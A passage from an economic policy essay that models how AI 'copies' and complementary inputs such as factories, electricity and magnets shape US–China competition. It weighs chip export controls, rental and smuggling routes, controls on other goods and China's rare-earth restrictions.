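At σ = 0.5, a tenfold lead in copies lets A produce 43% more than B when B has few copies, but only 4% more when B has ten times that number. A's chips may have cost it far more in the second case. If B had twice A's complements and a tenth of its copies, it would produce slightly more than A in the first row (1.50 against 1.43) and much more in the second (2.73 against 1.49).

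At σ = 2, the country with the larger AI workforce produces more even if its rival has twice the complements (2.96 versus 1.63), and its lead grows as both countries add copies. But output still isn't proportional to copies. Even if copies could do all the work of the complements, going from 1 to 10 would only quadruple output, because copies initially produce a third of it.

The evidence favours a σ below 1, so a tenfold lead in copies probably means much less than a tenfold lead in output. The lead in copies could still be worth a lot for a few years, while both countries have few copies.

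### Factories, power and allies

China has more than twice America's complements when measured by industrial electricity use, but not when measured by manufacturing value added. The United States also has complements that factory statistics omit, such as the revenue and financing that pay for new AI projects.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes the most direct case that complements matter. It divides AI into eight layers, from raw materials and energy to devices and applications, and argues that American policy dwells on chips, cloud services and models because the United States is strong there. China controls many of the magnets and batteries that go into robots and vehicles, so it could limit American use of AI in physical work. The Chinese government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, though Rhodium Group calls this target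 vague.

Other critics focus on energy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* warns that electricity could limit how fast AI expands and that China may be better placed to supply it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also called America vulnerable because of its energy supply (Fortune, 2026), though he has a commercial interest in selling chips to China.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) acknowledges China's talent, energy and data, but says "each of those inputs is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". That would be true if compute were a weak link, but if factories or electricity were weak links too, compute would be just as irrelevant without them. Feith calls compute the likely decisive factor because developers need it to train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. That argument is stronger for AI development than for the rest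 of the economy.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, concedes that China could overcome its disadvantage in model quality if it adopted slightly weaker AI faster and more effectively than democracies did, and also won customers abroad. China might overcome a disadvantage in the number of AI copies in the same way.

American allies could also supply missing complements. Rhodium Group argues that the United States can't match China's industrial scale alone but could do so together with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Germany. If allies doubled A's complements in the first row of the table, A's output at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1.43 to 2.73. Without that increase, A's output could not exceed 1.50, however many copies it added.

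### Who loses more from a withheld chip?

Falling returns reduce the value of a large AI workforce, but they also mean that an extra copy adds more output in the country with fewer copies. Suppose country A has 10 units of copies and country B has 1. A has enough new chips to run another unit, and can either keep them or sell them to B. At σ = 0.5, keeping the chips raises A's output by 0.4%, while selling them raises B's by 20% and cuts A's lead from 43% to 19%. A can therefore protect more than half of its lead by withholding the chips, even though they add little to its own output.

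Having fewer copies hurts B even more if it has plenty of machines. If B has twice A's complements, a second unit of copies would raise its output by 33%. The critics' evidence about China's factories and electricity therefore weakens the claim that America will win by having more AI workers, but strengthens the case that withholding chips slows China down.

Renting the chips to B may still be better policy than withholding them, because B would pay a lot for something that raises its output by 20%. If A charged half of the output the chips added, A's income would be 7% higher than before and 39% higher than B's. A government that cares about its own prosperity would probably prefer the deal. A government that worries about what B might do with the copies might refuse it, since the rent wouldn't undo the damage from a cyberattack.

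### When withholding chips costs the rival little

At σ = 0.5, another unit of copies would raise B's output by only 0.4% if B already had 10 units, and by 5% if B had one unit but only a fifth of A's complements. The argument for withholding chips is therefore strongest against a country that has many factories and few copies. At σ = 2 the argument is weaker because A would also gain a lot from the chips. Keeping them would add 0.18 to A's output, while selling them would add 0.30 to B's.

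B may also get chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Feith cites a median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. American export law doesn't prevent Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. Sometimes B may not want the chips it is offered. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, but none of the chips had arrived by April. Feith suggests that Beijing may have resisted the purchases to make Chinese developers rely on Huawei.

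A country with few chips can also reserve them for its most important work. If China protects weapons design and AI research, a shortage might only mean fewer customer-service agents. Its output would be lower, but the shortage might barely affect its military.

Over several years, a shortage also encourages substitutes. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese developers have coped by using designs that activate only part of a model for each token. Huang has warned that China would respond to export controls by making its own advanced chips. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so it would probably have pursued its own chips anyway. So far, the controls don't seem to have helped China catch up. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2%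 in 2027.

### A lead in AI research

Countries compete over AI research as well as total output, and a shortage of complementary inputs matters less in AI research because a country with more chips can also run more experiments. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute becomes a lead in algorithms, since developers with more compute can test more ideas. Somala thinks even a small lead in running AI researchers could become decisive.

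But a discovery can help a rival as well as the country that made it. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) explains that a million workers need a million computers, while any number of people can use one idea at once. Astral Codex Ten reports that most advances in one country soon reach the other, sometimes by theft.

Suppose A has ten times B's research effort but, because of duplicated work, progresses only 3.2 times as fast as it would with B's effort. If B learns of every discovery six months late, it never falls more than six months behind. A's extra researchers still matter, because A makes 3.2 times as much progress in those six months. But A would gain almost as much from keeping its discoveries secret for 18 months instead of six as from the tenfold increase in research effort.

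Recent evidence doesn't show the American lead over China steadily growing. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its chip controls. Anthropic puts the gap at several months or more and attributes its small size to smuggling, rented chips and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes distillation as a Chinese campaign to extract American capabilities. If Anthropic and CNAS are right, better security could extend the American lead without adding any AI researchers.

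### Attacks on weak links

Like cyber operations, mass surveillance needs many AI copies but hardly any factories. Feith expects AI to let states track and pressure individuals on a scale that earlier dictators could not achieve. This power might not show up in economic output, so a country could gain it even while its economy ran into bottlenecks.

However, a country doesn't need the larger workforce to do great harm. Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can be very harmful. His examples are attacks on the financial system and on a virology laboratory.

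Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, combined by a CES formula in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Making one task ten times as productive raises output by 5%, but cutting its productivity to a tenth lowers output by 31%. At σ = 0.3, the gain is 2% and the loss is 65%. At σ = 2, the gain is larger than the loss, because people can replace much of what the damaged task provided.

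The losses would be this large only if the damage lasted. If engineers repaired it within a week, the 31% would amount to about 0.6% of a year's output. Backup systems would reduce the loss further. Extra copies can help by finding flaws before attackers do. Anthropic reports that with access to its Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their 2025 monthly average. That gain came from a better model, but checking more software at once also requires more copies.

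Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead in AI to deter aggression. That lead might deter a government that fears retaliation, but a small group may have less to lose. In his February slides, Jones notes that nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are so rare. If AI let many people do comparable harm, a country could lead in output, research and cyber operations and still be less safe than before.

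### AI services abroad

A country with too few machines for its copies could still get some advantage from its larger workforce by renting copies to other countries, where they would work with those countries' machines. Suppose A has 10 units of copies at σ = 0.5 and rents one unit to each of five countries, each with one unit of its own and the same complements as A. Each customer's output rises by 20%. If A charges half of that gain, its income rises by 30% after subtracting what the five units would have produced at home.

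Heim argues that a shortage of compute limits China's ability to win influence in this way. But customers can run a model on their own chips, or on chips rented from a third country, if its developer releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that American chip controls don't stop such Chinese models from competing worldwide. According to Asia Society, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. This ranking leaves out customers who buy directly from American developers, and Anthropic says businesses still adopt open models less than the best closed ones. Even so, a cheap open model limits what A can charge for its copies.

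Open models also give the customer more control. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how an American order required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Rhodium Group reports that the episode made open models more attractive, because nobody can revoke access to them. A country that can cut off access to its AI workers has leverage over customers who depend on them, but each use of that leverage gives other customers a reason to find another supplier.

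China may give up this advantage. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. Anthropic also sees Chinese developers keeping more of their best models private. If foreign customers could use those models only through Chinese data centres, China would need enough chips to serve them, which would make Heim's argument much stronger.

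## What do these limits imply for export controls on goods other than chips?

The United States tries to slow China's AI mainly by restricting its access to chips. Since AI workers also need machines, power and instruments to be useful, a government could restrict those goods too. China already restricts exports of rare-earth magnets, which American factories need for motors.

### The chips China may buy

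Since 15 January 2026, American officials have reviewed applications to sell China some older AI chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy to chips with a total processing performance (a measure of raw speed) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. Officials still presume refusal for anything faster. The memory limit particularly affects how many copies of an AI model a chip can run. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and they may ship China at most half as many of each chip as they ship to American customers.

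Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports, based on congressional records, that officials approved nearly 880,000 chips. By the earlier estimates, a GB300 can run 8 to about 40 times as many agents as an H200, so the approved chips could run as many agents as roughly 20,000 to 110,000 GB300s.

Far fewer H200s seem to have arrived. China's government restricts imports of them, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At around $25,000 each, the chips would have cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of this generation of chips to China in the quarter to October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports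 that Nvidia said in November it had stopped shipping them.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented machines could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). In November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to close this route (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

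The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the limit on remote access exempts computing used only to recommend products or content.

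### Making copies and making them useful

Some goods help a country make more copies, including chipmaking machines, chip-design software and high-bandwidth memory (the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor). Restricting these goods reduces n in the CES formula, just as restricting chips does. Robots, laboratory instruments, batteries and magnets are complements, so restricting them reduces x. Power equipment can belong to either group, because a transformer may serve a data centre or a factory.

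The United States has concentrated its export controls on goods used to make more copies of AI workers. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls to delay China's advanced AI and its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Since 2019, the Dutch government has barred ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, from selling them to China. Chinese factories make AI chips with older ASML machines instead. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that only about 40% of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%, so a factory needs twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips.

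### When is a complement worth restricting?

Restricting exports of a complement does lasting harm to the target country only if four conditions hold. The good must be scarce there, since a country with idle robots loses little when it can't buy more. It must be hard to replace with something else. The countries imposing the control must supply most of it, and the target must need years to build its own supply. The table applies these conditions to five goods.

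| Good, and who would restrict it | Scarce in the target country? | Hard to replace? | Share supplied by the controlling side | Slow to build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots (US and allies) | Partly | Partly | Up to 45% of China's new robots | No |
| Large gas turbines (US and allies) | No | No | At least two thirds of the world's | Yes |
| Advanced laboratory instruments (US and allies) | In some fields | Often | Most of China's | Often |
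| Batteries (China) | Yes | Partly | Over three quarters of the world's | Yes |
| Rare-earth magnets (China) | Yes | Yes | 94% of the world's | Yes |

Robots are a poor target for export controls, mainly because China already makes more than half of the robots it installs. If all foreign supply stopped and Chinese makers expanded output by 25% a year, they would fill the gap in the third year. At the end of the second year, China would have only about 5% fewer robots than without the ban, because it would keep the robots it already had. The United States would also need Japan and Europe to join the ban, since few large makers of industrial robots are American.

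A ban on robot parts might do more damage. Robot joints need precise gears, and the Japanese company Nabtesco claims about 60% of the world market for the gears used in larger robots. But Chinese gear makers are improving, and a ban would give them the customers that Nabtesco lost.

Export controls on gas turbines would probably do little to limit China's electricity supply, even though three companies from the United States, Germany and Japan dominate the market and buyers wait years for delivery. Gas generates only about 3% of China's electricity, and China can build coal, solar, wind and nuclear plants without these turbines.

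Laboratory instruments come closest to meeting all four conditions. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports of certain mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by their mass, and flow cytometers, which measure individual cells. One reason was that data from these instruments could help develop AI for biology. But laboratories keep the instruments they already own, and Chinese companies are catching up in some fields. In March 2025 China banned imports of DNA sequencers from the American company Illumina, whose Chinese rival MGI makes similar machines.

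### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, a few of which are used in the strongest permanent magnets. Robots, electric cars, drones and missiles use these magnets, and motors without them are usually larger or weaker. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China made 94% of these magnets and refined 91% of the rare earths they contain. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) gives the same shares.

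China has introduced its controls in three rounds. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the first, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) the other two.

| Announced | What China restricted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials | Ban suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences and can't sell to the American military |
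| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including two that high-performance magnets need, dysprosium and terbium | In force; exporters need a licence for each case |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing equipment and battery materials, and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that the extension lasts only two months, while China negotiates a longer trade deal with Washington.

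The April controls, which also covered magnets, had quick effects. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. A ban on magnets hurts much sooner than a ban on robots or chips, because a factory uses up its stock of magnets within weeks or months, while robots and chips last for years.

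Restricting exports also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for new supplies from Australia and reduced China's share of its imports from about 90% to 60%. That took roughly a decade, which would be too slow for a country that needed robots within three years.

### Tighten, extend, build or bargain

Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to stop selling China both advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to track every chip that leaves the United States. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills with these aims to the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. One of them, the MATCH Act, would stop China from buying most of the older chipmaking machines it can still get.

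Weak enforcement is the main objection to relying on chip controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. If he is right, the controls have made those chips harder to get but haven't kept them from the developers that matter most. The November rule may reduce renting, but it relies on suppliers finding out who a data centre's customers are.

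Restricting older machines has further drawbacks. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which cars and household electronics use, and couldn't expand output without new machines. Chinese toolmakers have also raised their share of the domestic market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year, and a ban would speed up their growth. Their foreign rivals would lose revenue that pays for research. ASML earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026. These drawbacks would be easier to justify if Chinese factories stayed at a 40% yield for years, but nobody knows how long yields will remain that low.

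A second policy would extend the controls to complements, as the United States began to do with laboratory instruments. China could retaliate; it announced its ban on exports of gallium and other minerals a day after the December 2024 rules on memory and chipmaking equipment. If Japan stopped selling China robot gears, China could stop selling Japan the magnets that its robot makers need. Controls on complements also do more harm to ordinary trade, because car factories and hospitals unrelated to AI use the same gears and instruments.

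Rhodium Group and Americans for Responsible Innovation put more emphasis on what the United States and its allies can build, from factories to power supplies. Building these takes time and often requires imports. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that 80% of America's large power transformers would come from abroad in 2025. MP Materials, an American rare-earth company that the Pentagon partly owns, plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. President Trump said in November that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months, which Freedom Bunker calls too optimistic. His administration also plans a 20% tariff on China. If it covers machinery and electrical parts, it will make some of the scarce inputs more expensive.

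The Trump administration has also bargained with export controls. In July 2025 it lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May, after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China suspended its October rare-earth controls for the same period.

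Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defends H200 sales by arguing that they strengthen American technology. But Business Today reports that over 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military. Bargains over chips and magnets are also unequal, because the chips China buys keep working for years, while China can stop approving magnet exports next month.

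### Which does China lack more, copies or complements?

Whether to restrict copies or complements depends on which the target country has less of. The table shows how much a 10% cut in either would reduce the country's output at σ = 0.5 and s = 1/3, with both inputs measured relative to the starting level.

| Target's copies | Target's complements | Loss from 10% fewer copies | Loss from 10% fewer complements |
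|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5% | 9.6% |

Chip controls are more effective than controls on other goods against a country in the first row, but they have almost no effect on a country in the last row. At σ = 2, the pattern in those two rows reverses, because a country that can easily replace one input with another depends most on the input it has plenty of.

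The last column also overstates what a real control could do. Even a complete ban on foreign robots would cut China's robot stock by only about 5%, and robots are a small part of all complements. To cut complements by 10%, a government would need to control a good that many machines depend on, such as magnets, which China controls.

China's demand for chips suggests that it is closer to the first row. Alibaba asked to buy about 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000. Companies may ask for more than they need when they expect officials to cut their requests, but they have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad unless they are short of them. The chips waiting in Hong Kong are weaker evidence of a surplus than they seem, because the government is holding them back from Chinese companies that want them. However, MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese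 media, that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity was idle. Much of it was badly located or unsuited to running AI for customers, so chips can sit idle in one place while there is a shortage in another.

Chip rental prices would be better evidence. If the same chip costs much more to rent in China than elsewhere, even after allowing for the legal risk, copies of AI workers are probably scarce there. Long waits for factory space, test laboratories or robots, while chips are cheap and idle, would suggest that these complements are the scarce inputs.

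The recent rules also provide two natural tests. Tencent received approval for every chip it requested, while Alibaba received approval for about 8%. If Nvidia's deliveries had followed the same pattern, researchers could compare how much the two companies' output grew, although the companies differ in many other ways. The second test comes when the 90-day period for existing data centres ends in mid-February 2027. If Chinese developers then lose rented chips and respond by raising prices or rationing use, copies were scarce. If their customers' output hardly changes, something else was limiting it, or the developers have found other chips.
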